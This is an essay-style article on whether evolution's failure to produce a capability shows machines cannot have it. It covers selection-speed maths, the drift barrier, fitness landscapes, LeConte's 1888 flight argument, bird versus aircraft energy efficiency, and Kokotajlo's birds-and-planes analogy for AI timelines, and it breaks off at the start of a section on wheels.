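# "Evolution has not done it, so it cannot be done" as an argument in AI forecasting

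## The argument and what natural selection can and cannot find

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have long compared machines with living things. For most of the field's history, the human brain was the only known example of general intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts, which makes it an undisputed existence proof that a 20-watt object can be intelligent. Forecasters also argue from what organisms lack. If no organism has something, such as a brain that does the same work on a hundredth of the energy or a mind far above the best human ones, they conclude that engineers cannot build it either, or will find it very hard. They reason that natural selection, the process by which inherited variants that leave more offspring become common over generations, has had more than three billion years, so some creature would have a better design by now if one existed.

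Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No organism has X.
2. X would have been an advantage to organisms that had it.
3. When an advantage of that kind is available, natural selection finds it in the time it has had.
4. So nobody can build X, or building X is very hard.

The first premise, that evolution has not done it, is usually easy to check, although it can be wrong, as when bacteria were found to have rotary motors. Most of the argument's problems are in the second and third premises and in the meaning of "can" in the conclusion.

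People who use the argument tend not to distinguish between three conclusions. The boldest is that X is physically impossible, so no arrangement of matter could have it. For example, Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* presents a reading of the biologist John Maynard Smith in which human-type intelligence is the most that the universe can ever produce. A more modest conclusion is that X is beyond engineers' current skill and tools, which could stop being true next year. The narrowest is that X is impossible for anything that, like an organism, has to grow from a single cell, build itself out of its food, repair itself and reproduce.

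No animal has tooth enamel made of diamond, and probably no animal could. But diamond exists, and engineers have been making it in presses since the 1950s. The absence of a feature from nature bears directly only on what organisms can have. Concluding that physics rules the feature out requires the further premise that matter has the same limits as organisms, and concluding that engineers cannot build it requires the premise that they have no useful means that selection lacked. Both premises are sometimes true, but each needs its own evidence.

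### How selection searches

A mutation is a copying error in an organism's genes. Most mutations do nothing or do harm. Occasionally one raises its carrier's fitness, which is the number of offspring it is expected to leave relative to its rivals, and the mutation then has some chance of spreading. Over enough generations, this process can produce an eye. But selection acts only on a mutation's current effect on fitness. A mutation that would become useful once three others were in place gets no advantage from that beforehand, and one that is slightly harmful now tends to disappear, no matter how good a design it could have led to.

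In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why natural selection is slow to build machinery with interdependent parts. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that already have variant A. While 1% of the population has A, B helps only one in a hundred of its carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading through the whole population is about one in a thousand. In practice, B spreads only once A is common, which takes roughly a thousand generations, and a third part that depends on B spreads only once B is common too. A programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, designing the first to work with parts that don't exist yet.

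The comparison slightly understates what selection can do. Variants that do not depend on each other can spread at the same time, and in sexual species the shuffling of genes between parents brings them together in one organism, as Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*. But each step must still immediately benefit the organism that carries it.

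### How fast one improvement spreads

For the simplest case the speed follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose that carriers of a variant leave 1 + s offspring for every one that non-carriers leave, and that each copy of the gene brings this advantage regardless of which other copy sits beside it (biologists call this genic selection). Let p be the variant's share of the population. The odds p/(1 − p) then grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, and by about e^(st) over t generations if s is small. Solving for t gives the time for a rise from p₀ to p₁:

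t ≈ (1/s) × ln[ p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)) ]

LibreTexts' textbook chapter *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives the same formula. If a variant has an advantage of a tenth of a percent (s = 0.001) and starts in 0.01% of the population, the bracket for reaching 50% is 0.5 × 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.5) = 9,999. Its natural logarithm is 9.21, and dividing by 0.001 gives about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years for humans at 25 years a generation.

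*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the same figure of 9,200 generations but wrongly applies it to a *recessive* mutation, one that helps only organisms with two copies of it. When a recessive variant makes up 0.01% of the gene pool, only one organism in a hundred million has two copies, so selection has almost no effect on it. Lecture notes from the University of Utah show that the change per generation depends on p² instead of p, where p is the variant's share of the gene pool. Integrating from a starting share p₀ to a final share p₁ adds a term, 1/p₀ − 1/p₁, to the logarithm. Here the extra term is 9,998, against 9.21 for the logarithm, and the total comes to about ten million generations. In humans that would be 250 million years, and in any real population chance would eliminate or fix the variant long before then. The correction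 enlarges the set of improvements that selection may not have had time to make.

These times also depend on the variant surviving its first few generations, when a few accidents can wipe it out. Yudkowsky quotes the standard result that a new variant with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of taking hold. A variant with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore has about a 94% chance of disappearing, and one with a 0.1% advantage has about a 99.8% chance. A variant that does take hold needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread from a single copy to nearly all of a population of N, so one with a 1% advantage needs about 2,763 generations in a population of a million.

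Strong selection can spread a mutation through a population quickly. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with an HIV-like virus, which researchers began treating with an antiviral drug in the twelfth week of infection. A resistance mutation was undetectable in week 13 but present throughout the viral population by week 20. In humans, a variant that lets adults digest milk is absent from Central European remains more than 5,000 years old but now has a frequency above 70% in many European populations. To spread that far in around 200 generations, the variant must have given an advantage of several percent per generation.

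Evolution's slowness can therefore explain why a trait is absent when the need is recent, the gain is tiny, or the variant is recessive. It is a poor explanation when the need is old and steady. Animals have existed for more than 500 million years, so an ordinary 0.1% improvement that takes only one mutation would have had time to arise and spread many times over in most lineages.

### The drift barrier

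Tiny gains face a second difficulty, which more time does not solve. The number of offspring an organism leaves depends on luck as well as merit, so in a finite population the share of any variant changes partly at random. Biologists call this genetic drift. Its strength depends on the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift. Ne is usually far smaller than the actual headcount. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, put the strength of drift at 1/Ne for organisms with one copy of each gene and 1/(2Ne) for organisms with two. Selection cannot reliably promote advantages or remove disadvantages that are well below this level, which they call the drift barrier.

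Geneticists commonly put the long-run effective size of the human population near 10,000, which would set the barrier at about 0.005%. *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks* points out that the 2s rule no longer holds for variants below the barrier, and that their chance of taking over falls to roughly 1/(2N), the same as for a mutation with no effect.

An organ can thus fall short of its best in many ways, each too small for selection to repair. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) shows that a trait can also fall short because mutations push it in one direction more often than in the other. The population's average then settles away from the optimum. Selection still favours the optimum, which the population could reach but could not hold.

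There is decent evidence that the barrier is real. The theory predicts that species with larger effective populations should have lower mutation rates, because selection in larger populations can favour even slight improvements in copying accuracy. *Wanted* (2026), a paper on random variation in cells, cites a fit across cellular life in which population size accounts for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates.

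Lynch and colleagues looked for the same effect in growth, using the fastest recorded growth rates for 934 kinds of organism. Among bacteria that live on organic food, larger species grow faster, and the researchers conclude that selection has brought bacteria to about the highest rate that ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, allow. Among animals and single-celled organisms with complex cells, the trend reverses, and maximum growth falls roughly as the −0.2 power of adult mass. The usual physical explanations, such as the difficulty of supplying a large body with nutrients, predict a steeper fall, with a power between −1/4 and −1/3. Lynch and colleagues propose instead that slightly harmful mutations accumulate in larger organisms because they live in smaller populations, though they do not claim that this explains the whole trend. If they are broadly right, the absence of faster-growing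 species is evidence of a physical limit in bacteria, but mostly of a genetic limit in crustaceans.

Drift can explain why organisms miss the last percent of performance, and perhaps a good deal more where small defects accumulate, but it cannot explain why a single change that would have made a large difference never became established in a lineage.

### Peaks and mazes

The relevant picture for the large differences is the fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each possible genotype is a point on a map, its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. Selection moves a population uphill and may bring it to a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse but a larger change could improve.

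Srivastava and colleagues review attempts to measure how often this happens. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at breaking down antibiotics. They built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance each one gave. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them, because a mutation that helps alongside some mutations can hurt alongside others. One can read this result as showing that selection is blocked on 85% of the routes, or that it can still reach the better enzyme, since bacteria need only one of the 18 open routes.

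Later work on larger landscapes somewhat supports the second reading. The maps for two other bacterial proteins have many peaks, yet populations can reach the high ones from most starting points. A small population can also escape a low peak when a slightly harmful variant takes over by chance, which leaves the population free to climb somewhere else. In a large population, harmful mutants can survive in small numbers long enough to produce a double mutant fitter than those at the peak, a process biologists call stochastic tunnelling. Srivastava and colleagues warn that it is hard to generalise because researchers have measured only a limited number of landscapes in this detail. The measured landscapes also concern single molecules, and nobody has a comparable map for a body plan or a brain.

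Selection can fail to reach a fitness peak even when no local optimum stands in the way. In 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev argued in *Genetics* that the climb itself can be too long. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes the idea as turning the mountain into a maze. Some of Kaznatcheev's landscapes have a single peak and no local optima below it, and the peak can be reached from any starting point in no more steps than there are genes. Yet a population that always moves to the fittest neighbouring variant takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. In one example, which Srivastava and colleagues quote, a population with 120 genes would take longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak, even if a new variant swept through it every second.

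A more general claim is that on some fitness landscapes no evolutionary process reaches even a local peak in feasible time. Kaznatcheev (2013) explains in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that this claim rests on a standard but unproved assumption about a class of search problems. The paper also shows, without that assumption, that a popular model of interacting genes includes landscapes and starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long.

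If real landscapes were like this, the argument would be much weaker, because you can't tell where the top is from a population that is still climbing. Nobody knows whether real landscapes are like this, and Srivastava and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about nature from these constructions, which greatly simplify how populations evolve. The length of the climb also depends on the rule for choosing steps. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, identify a broad class of single-peaked landscapes on which many methods reach the top quickly, including one that picks uphill steps at random. On the same landscapes, always taking the steepest step can still require exponentially many steps.

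Simulations of evolving new functions also give mixed evidence. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, show that on many fitness landscapes the time to find a new function grows exponentially with the length of the gene involved, even when broad slopes lead towards the target. Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026), in *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, find much slower growth in a different model. They simulated networks of 5 to 1,000 logic gates that evolve by rewiring one connection at a time, and counted the mutations before the network computed a new function. The count grew roughly in proportion to the number of gates, and their fitted curve gives about 7,400 mutations for the largest networks. Nearly all of these were neutral changes to wires that did not affect the output, and at most four improvements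 were necessary. The target was one of only 16 possible functions of two inputs, so the result is encouraging for simple new functions but provides little evidence about complicated ones.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

The most careful treatment of when evolution's failure to produce something is evidence that it can't be done comes from the ethics of human enhancement. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) consider drugs and genetic changes that might improve memory, mood or health. For each proposed change, they ask why, if it would be an improvement, "have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They suggest imagining evolution as a surpassingly great engineer, then looking for places where the comparison fails, because a lesser engineer might do better there. In the 2021 version, Bostrom and colleagues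 sort the possible answers into three categories.

The first heading is altered tradeoffs. Natural selection shaped traits under conditions that no longer hold. Some changes are in resources. A strong appetite for rich food and a readiness to store fat were useful when meals were uncertain, but they do harm where food is always available. Other changes are in demands. Constant alertness to movement at the edge of vision was useful around predators but is distracting in an office. Brain size may also belong here, since scarce food and the width of the birth canal both limited it.

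Value discordance, a difference between what people want and what leaves more offspring, explains why evolution has not produced some things people want. Contraception is the clearest example. It is unsurprising that humans have no voluntary off-switch for fertility, and a mediocre engineer can supply one without being better at design than evolution. The same reasoning applies to machines, since natural selection never favored animals for factoring large numbers or reading ten thousand contracts in a night.

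The remaining heading, evolutionary incapacity, covers improvements that would have raised fitness and that selection nonetheless failed to deliver. Bostrom and colleagues divide it into three overlapping types:

- **Fundamental inability.** Selection has no way to make the thing at all. Diamond tooth enamel is their example, along with titanium skeletons and fast silicon chips to assist the brain.
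- **Local optima.** The human appendix becomes infected easily, and before surgery that often meant death. A smaller appendix seems to become infected more often, so selection cannot shrink it away by degrees, and removing it in one step may be out of reach.
- **Lags.** The improvement is spreading but has not had time to finish. About 35% of the world's adults can digest milk, thanks to variants that selection has favoured for only 5,000 to 10,000 years.

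Some local optima are less obvious. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. The best arrangement would be for everybody to have exactly one, but inheritance prevents this because when both parents have one copy, each child has a 25% chance of getting two. The peacock's tail is a different kind of local optimum. Peafowl as a species would probably do better if males had a less burdensome way to advertise their health, but a male that grows a modest tail finds no mate. Selection favours traits that benefit the individual carrier, so a change that would help only if the whole population had it can remain permanently out of reach.

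Bostrom and colleagues attach a condition to fundamental inability that matters a great deal for AI. Selection must have been unable to produce the same *effect* by any route, not just unable to use the engineer's *means*. Otherwise, the challenge remains unanswered. Animals have no silicon chips because they cannot grow them, but this does not explain why they have no faster or more efficient way of thinking, unless that requires silicon or something else that cells cannot make.

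Bostrom and colleagues advise caution when nobody can plausibly explain why the trait is missing, and they expect the change to fail when the best explanation implies that it would do harm. When there is a convincing reason why the trait would not have evolved even if it were beneficial, they see no special ground for pessimism, though the project may still fail for ordinary reasons. Critics have objected that this method assumes organisms are close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the method is meant to find the ways in which organisms are not optimal, and that overrating evolution would only produce too many false alarms. That is a fair defence in medicine, where a false alarm usually means forgoing a drug that would have worked. It works poorly in forecasting, because a forecaster who overrates evolution predicts that a machine is impossible when it is a few years off, and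 that error is in no sense cautious.

### How much an absence counts

This calculation, which uses invented numbers, illustrates how the argument depends on premise 3. Let q be the chance that evolution would have produced X if X is possible. The chance that no organism has X is then 1 if X is impossible and 1 − q if X is possible. The absence of X is therefore 1/(1 − q) times as likely if X is impossible as if it is possible. This ratio is called the Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds of impossibility by it gives the new odds.

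If q is 0.9, the factor is 10, and somebody who began at even odds should now be 91% confident that X is impossible. If q is only 0.05, because X requires furnaces or offers a benefit that no animal could use, the factor is about 1.05, and the same observation moves even odds to 51%. The prior also matters. A physicist with good independent reasons to be 90% sure that X is possible should come down only to about 47%, even when q is 0.9.

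The argument has to use "possible" in the same sense throughout. Suppose q is 0.9 if X is possible *for an organism*, but only half of the ways X might be buildable *at all* are open to organisms. For the question engineers care about, q is then 0.45, the factor is 1.8, and even odds that X is impossible rise to about 65%. X's absence in nature is therefore much weaker evidence about machines than about organisms, for which it is nearly conclusive.

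The value of q depends mainly on four conditions. First, there must be a path to X on which every step increases fitness, or reduces it so little that drift or tunnelling can carry a population across. Second, cells must be able to make X, or something with the same effect, from the materials they have. Third, X must give the organism carrying it an advantage larger than the drift barrier in the conditions where that organism lived. Fourth, there must have been enough generations in enough lineages for one of them to find the path by chance.

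All four conditions have to hold together, so q can be much lower than the probability of any one of them. If each has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, q is 0.41 and the Bayes factor is 1.7. At 95% each, q is 0.81 and the factor is 5.4.

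## Flight: a failed forecast and a comparison of birds with aircraft

In November 1888 the American geologist Joseph LeConte published "The Problem of a Flying Machine" in *Popular Science Monthly*. It is an unusually clear use of the argument, and the evidence to check it arrived within fifteen years. LeConte regarded birds as flying machines that natural selection had perfected over ages, and he reasoned from them in four steps:

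1. No flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds. Nature has reached that limit and "with her utmost effort" has failed to pass it.
2. An animal is a more effective machine than any that engineers can hope to make, so a flying machine cannot weigh more than fifty pounds either.
3. A flying machine with its fuel and pilot must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds. A bird's pilot is a brain of perhaps an ounce, but a machine has to lift a whole person.
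4. So a true flying machine, one that raises, supports and propels itself, is physically impossible.

On December 17, 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. LeConte had died two years earlier. Popular Science Monthly (1904), which had printed his proof, reported the Wrights' success in its March issue, in a survey of aeronautics by the engineer Octave Chanute.

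LeConte was right about the weight of the machine. The Wright Flyer weighed about 605 pounds empty and 750 with a pilot, so his estimate was, if anything, too low.

LeConte's fifty-pound limit is fair for living animals, since the heaviest flying birds today are bustards of about forty pounds, but it seems too low for extinct ones. In the 1970s palaeontologists described *Quetzalcoatlus northropi*, a pterosaur from Texas with a wingspan of ten metres or more. Most recent estimates put its weight at 200 to 250 kilograms (440 to 550 pounds). These estimates are rough, and a few palaeontologists doubt that the largest pterosaurs flew. But if the usual figures are right and it did fly, an animal heavier than LeConte's lightest possible machine was flying some 70 million years ago, and his conclusion would not follow even if engineers could never do better than animals.

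"No organism has X" is supposed to be the easy premise to check, but LeConte, a geologist, checked it mainly against living animals. The fifty-pound limit may not be a limit on animal flight in general. Birds jump into the air with their legs, which are dead weight once they are flying. Pterosaurs probably vaulted off all four limbs, so they launched with the same muscles they flew with. If so, the limit comes from the body plan birds inherited.

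The remaining claim is that animals are the more effective machines. Whether this is true depends on what "effective" means. LeConte's proof conflates how much power a flier has for its weight with how little energy it wastes, and these turned out to be very different.

### Why size limits muscle-powered flight

LeConte had identified a real problem with scaling up a bird. A bird twice as long as another of identical shape has eight times the mass but only four times the wing area, so each square metre of its wing has to hold up twice the weight. Lift is proportional to wing area and to the square of airspeed, so the larger bird must fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up.

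For birds of the same shape and mass m, this gives a flying speed proportional to m^(1/6). Drag is proportional to weight, and the power needed is drag times speed:

power needed ∝ m × m^(1/6) = m^(7/6)

The power available grows more slowly. A kilogram of muscle does roughly the same work at each stroke in a small bird as in a large one, but large birds have to flap more slowly. If the fastest safe wingbeat falls in proportion to length, as m^(−1/3), then

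power available ∝ m × m^(−1/3) = m^(2/3)

The ratio of power available to power needed therefore falls as m^(−1/2), so it is a tenth as large for a bird a hundred times heavier. The zoologist Colin Pennycuick made this calculation standard in the study of bird flight. The exponents are only approximate because larger birds have different proportions from smaller ones, but they explain why flapping animals above a certain size cannot take off, and why the heaviest birds struggle to take off and soar when they can.

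An engine with a propeller doesn't depend on a wingbeat that slows with size, so its power can grow in proportion to its mass. The margin then falls only as m^(−1/6), and a hundredfold increase in mass reduces it by about half instead of nine tenths. Engineers can compensate for the remaining loss by giving more of the aircraft's weight to the engine or by designing a better engine. The Boeing 747-400 takes off at up to 397 tonnes, roughly 20,000 times the weight of the heaviest flying bird.

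Exceeding LeConte's limit did not even require an engine. In 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. Aircraft and pilot together weighed a little under 100 kilograms, more than four times the limit, even though human muscle is much weaker for its weight than a bird's. Allen needed only about a third of a horsepower because the aircraft flew very slowly on wings that spanned 96 feet and consisted mostly of carbon-fibre tubing, foam and plastic film. No animal could grow such a wing, and one that did could not fold it, flap it or survive a gust. LeConte was wrong about the limit for muscle-powered machines too, because he had assumed that the builder would be working with bone and feathers.

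### The energy efficiency of birds and aircraft

AI Impacts, a research group that studies questions relevant to forecasting AI, compared the energy efficiency of two animals and nine aircraft to see how human engineers do against evolution on a problem both have solved. Its comparison, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), uses two measures. The first is the distance a flier covers per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule. The second multiplies that figure by the flier's mass, to account for how much weight it moves. The ranges run from the results with the most pessimistic inputs to those with the most optimistic.

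| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang (fighter, 1940s) | 0.25–0.50 | 0.073–0.092 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Vickers Vimy (bomber, 1910s) | 0.081–0.25 | 0.025–0.05 |
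| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model aircraft) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Paramotor (powered paraglider) | 0.058–0.10 | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.036–0.12 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

*Flights of wonder*, a short post announcing the finished project, concludes that "Evolution mostly won". The albatross and the butterfly both travel farther per unit of energy than any of the machines, and the butterfly beats the best machine by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. When mass is also taken into account, the albatross still beats the 747 by a factor of about two to eight.

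The difference in weight more than accounts for the butterfly's lead. The butterfly weighs 0.6 grams, and a 747 weighs several hundred million times as much. Per joule, the 747 carries each kilogram of its weight about three times as far. The butterfly figures are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) calls them "very rough estimates" from a handful of confusing papers. According to *Flights of wonder*, some researchers in this area attached plasticine to dead butterflies and threw them across a room.

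The albatross is more interesting, and a little physics shows where its lead comes from. In level flight, thrust has to equal drag, and drag is the flier's weight divided by its glide ratio, which is how many metres it travels forward for each metre it sinks when gliding. Mass times distance per unit of energy is then

score = (glide ratio × efficiency) / g

where efficiency is the share of fuel or food energy that becomes useful thrust, and g is 9.8 m/s². A 747 has a glide ratio of about 17 and turns roughly 35% of its fuel energy into thrust, which gives 0.61. That matches the middle of the range that Fernandez (2020) calculated for AI Impacts from the plane's fuel consumption of 10.77 kilograms per kilometre.

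An albatross has a glide ratio of about 20, and muscle turns perhaps 20–25% of food energy into work. On muscle power alone, it should score 0.4 to 0.5, no better than the 747. Its actual score is about five times higher because it takes most of its energy from the wind. AI Impacts notes that both animals ride air currents but does not count the wind as energy spent. Sailplane pilots can also ride air currents, and have flown more than 3,000 kilometres with no fuel after launch. A sailplane would therefore win this comparison outright, but AI Impacts did not include one.

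So birds have no large advantage over aircraft as engines with wings. The biologist Jim Usherwood goes further, saying in Live Science's *The Flaws of Human Flight* that most winged creatures, "from insects to pigeons", fly inefficiently, partly because they must overcome the inertia of their flapping wings. He warns engineers against presuming that biology is efficient. Birds are still far ahead in other respects. They can land on a branch, take off from rough ground, heal their own wings and reproduce.

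AI Impacts regards its results as weak evidence about the best achievable performance, because the sample is small and neither evolution nor the engineers were aiming at these two measures alone. It also notes that, with mass included, all eleven fliers fall within two orders of magnitude, and suggests that this band may be natural for some reason. The formula provides a reason, because efficiency cannot exceed 100% and practical wings rarely have a glide ratio above a few dozen. A flier that supplies the energy for its own thrust therefore cannot do much better than the 747.

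In this case, the best evolved design was a decent guide to how efficient engineers could make an aircraft, but not to how much weight it could lift. The albatross is about fifty times as energy-efficient as the Wright Flyer was, so LeConte was right that the animal was the better machine in that sense. The Flyer flew anyway because petrol holds a great deal of energy, and an aircraft can waste most of it as long as the engine is powerful enough for its weight.

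### Kokotajlo's argument from birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applies the same lesson to the brain. He criticizes a common argument that transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) must be far off. People who make this argument pick a property that seems important to how the brain works, note that nobody knows how to give it to a machine and that evolution took a very long time to produce it, and conclude that transformative AI is a long way away. They use evolution to argue that such AI is very hard to build, not that it is impossible.

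Kokotajlo presents the dispute as two dialogues between characters called Shorty and Longs. In the AI version, Shorty says that brains are giant neural networks and that size and training time are the key variables. Once engineers can train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human childhood and adulthood, Shorty expects the remaining details to take only a few years. Longs replies that brains learn by different rules, repair themselves, and need much less data for reasons nobody understands. In the version set in the late 1800s, Shorty says that the key variable is an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and expects flying machines soon after engines match bird muscle. Longs replies that birds flap their wings, and that nobody knows how they soar for miles without flapping or steer without crashing.

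Everything Longs says about birds was reasonable at the time, but Shorty was right about aircraft. Kokotajlo's explanation is that evolution makes things complex, mysterious and efficient by default, even when something simple and wasteful would serve human purposes. He asks the reader to suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. The brain would look exactly as it does now, for several reasons:

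- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and be very hard to give birth to. Evolution does better to pack the same ability into a smaller organ with specialised parts and clever shortcuts.
- A childhood ten times longer would give predators and accidents ten times as long to kill the child. Inborn instincts are cheaper than more learning.
- Evolution is testing millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it gets elaborate optimisations almost for free.
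- A blank-slate brain might be highly capable and still leave few offspring, because nothing would make it want to. Much of the brain's inborn structure may exist to direct its owner towards reproduction, with little effect on how clever the owner is.

Evolved things are also hard to understand in general. Long after aircraft became routine, engineers still lacked a complete theory of flapping flight.

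The brain's complexity is about as likely if AI is easy as if it is hard, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the observation should barely change anyone's estimate of how hard AI is. I think this reasoning holds, with one qualification. The brain's complexity is evidence against the idea that a simple network of the *same* size and training could do everything the brain does, since evolution would probably have favored it. But it is very weak evidence about a network that may be ten or a hundred times larger, which engineers have the option of building.

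### Engine power and the date of the first flight

Kokotajlo guessed that the ratio of power to weight had decided when people learned to fly, and he wrote part of the essay before looking for data. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for historical engines. A graph of their power per kilogram shows that engines improved steadily through the nineteenth century and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time of the Wrights' flights. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

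The data are rough. Many of the steam-engine points use the weight of a whole locomotive, so those engines were better than they appear, perhaps by a factor of two. The bar for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo did not think either problem changed the overall picture much. The two best steam engines on the graph needed no correction, and Nanjajjar, after a little searching, did not think other birds' muscles were significantly different.

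People working on flight at the time mostly worried about balance rather than engine power. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had concluded by 1891 that existing engines were good enough, according to HistoryNet. Watching gulls and buzzards rock and balance in the air convinced him that a machine would need "something more than mechanical power", as *The Langley Aerodrome* recounts. Chanute also saw balance as the main problem. In the August 1893 part of the series *Aeroplanes*, he wrote that Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pilot, had taken on the most difficult problem, keeping a machine balanced.

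Langley's career supports both sides. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley* records that his unmanned steam-powered models flew 3,200 and 4,200 feet in 1896, the second at about thirty miles an hour. Each weighed less than thirty pounds, so they were consistent with LeConte's argument. In 1903 Langley tried a full-sized version with a pilot and a petrol engine that gave nearly four times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights' engine. The aircraft crashed into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded, so power was plainly not sufficient. Still, once light petrol engines existed, two teams with very different methods made attempts within days of each other, roughly as Kokotajlo's claim about the decade implies.

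However, an aircraft does not have to match bird muscle to fly. The Gossamer Albatross flew on human muscle, which by Kokotajlo's own estimate delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as a bird's. How much power an aircraft needs depends on its wings and materials, so it is partly luck that the first powered flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle.

Kokotajlo argues that extra power makes a workable design easier to find, though he does not claim that it rescues a bad one. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times stronger. But with such engines, inventors could have succeeded with crude and wasteful designs, and would have needed fewer of the Wrights' insights. He expects larger networks and longer training to help AI researchers in the same way. His example aircraft was U-shaped, with rotors on its tips and a low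 centre of gravity. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise a craft of that kind, and Kokotajlo conceded the error but kept the general point.

### The arguments that survive, and the objections

Kokotajlo accepts that some arguments from the brain could be stronger, but they would have to show that transformative AI needs the property in question and that engineers will not achieve it soon after they can build large enough systems and train them for long enough. His example of such a property is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples.

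The bad version of the argument is only that people learn from far less data than machines do. Aeroplanes work fine, even though a bird that used energy as wastefully would starve. The better version is that jobs such as running a company or designing new chips do not supply enough data for a slow learner, which would make expensive mistakes and acquire skills that were already out of date. Its other premises are that researchers have tried for decades to close the gap, and that larger networks learn more from each example but, on the existing trend, would remain behind humans even at several orders of magnitude above their 2021 size. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its claims, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency or its control.

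In the discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with most of the essay but expected networks to go on needing more data than people, because evolution has built knowledge into the brain that a network has to learn. Kokotajlo then added an argument against his own position. A network that learns inefficiently takes more computation to train, and computation is scarce in the short run, so transformative AI may need data efficiency to arrive soon, even if it doesn't need it in general. The Wrights could ignore wasted petrol because they had plenty of it, but waste matters when the wasted resource limits the project. Kokotajlo still doubted that the gap would last, since people he trusted expected known techniques to reduce it a great deal. Another reader later cited EfficientZero, a 2021 system that reached human-level scores on Atari games after about two hours of play on each,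 as a sign that data efficiency was not the decades-long problem it had been supposed to be.

Another objection is that flight may be an easier problem than intelligence, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved powered flight independently, whereas human-level intelligence appeared only once. Kokotajlo answered that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, many of which have evolved separately in different animals. The objector granted that whatever made intelligence hard for evolution might not be hard for engineers, but thought that a bundle of specialised abilities fits badly with the idea that a simple network only needs to be larger. That reply seems fair, but it concerns how brains came to have those abilities, and a network might acquire them all through one kind of training.

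The strongest objection to using flight as a precedent is that whoever chose it already knew how it had turned out. One reader proposed nuclear fusion instead. A Shorty of the 1950s could have said that temperature, pressure and control of the plasma were the key variables, that the stars prove fusion possible, and that the details would take a few years. Seventy years later there was still no commercial fusion power station. Kokotajlo had already called flight weak evidence for short timelines, and had asked for a more thorough study of attempts to build something with an obvious biological counterpart, to see whether flight was typical.

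## Wheels and radio: useful devices that animals lack

Animals fly, so LeConte was wrong only about how far engineers could surpass them. No animal moves on wheels or communicates by radio, so anyone who applied the argument strictly would have ruled out both. People have had wheels for more than 5,000 years and radio for over a century. The argument's conclusion is therefore false in both cases, which raises the question of which premise failed.

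Biologists have argued about wheels in print for decades. In "Why the Wheels Won't Go" (1983), Michael LaBarbera, an anatomist at the University of Chicago, calls the question of why animals lack wheels part of biology's "professional folklore" and remarks that every biologist has a favourite set of explanations (quoted in Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don’t Animals Have Wheels?*, 2013). The absence of radio in animals has attracted much less discussion. The physics of radio is well established, but using it to explain why no animal has a radio is mostly conjecture.

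### How much energy wheels save

In *Nature* in April 1983, the physiologist Jared Diamond discussed LaBarbera's paper and compared how much energy various travellers use to move a gram of weight one kilometre. The figures in the middle column below come from *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants* (alpines, 1983), a post to a Usenet joke group that copied out much of Diamond's article. The right-hand column converts them to the measure that AI Impacts used for birds and aircraft, on which higher is better.

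| Traveller | Calories per gram per kilometre | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|
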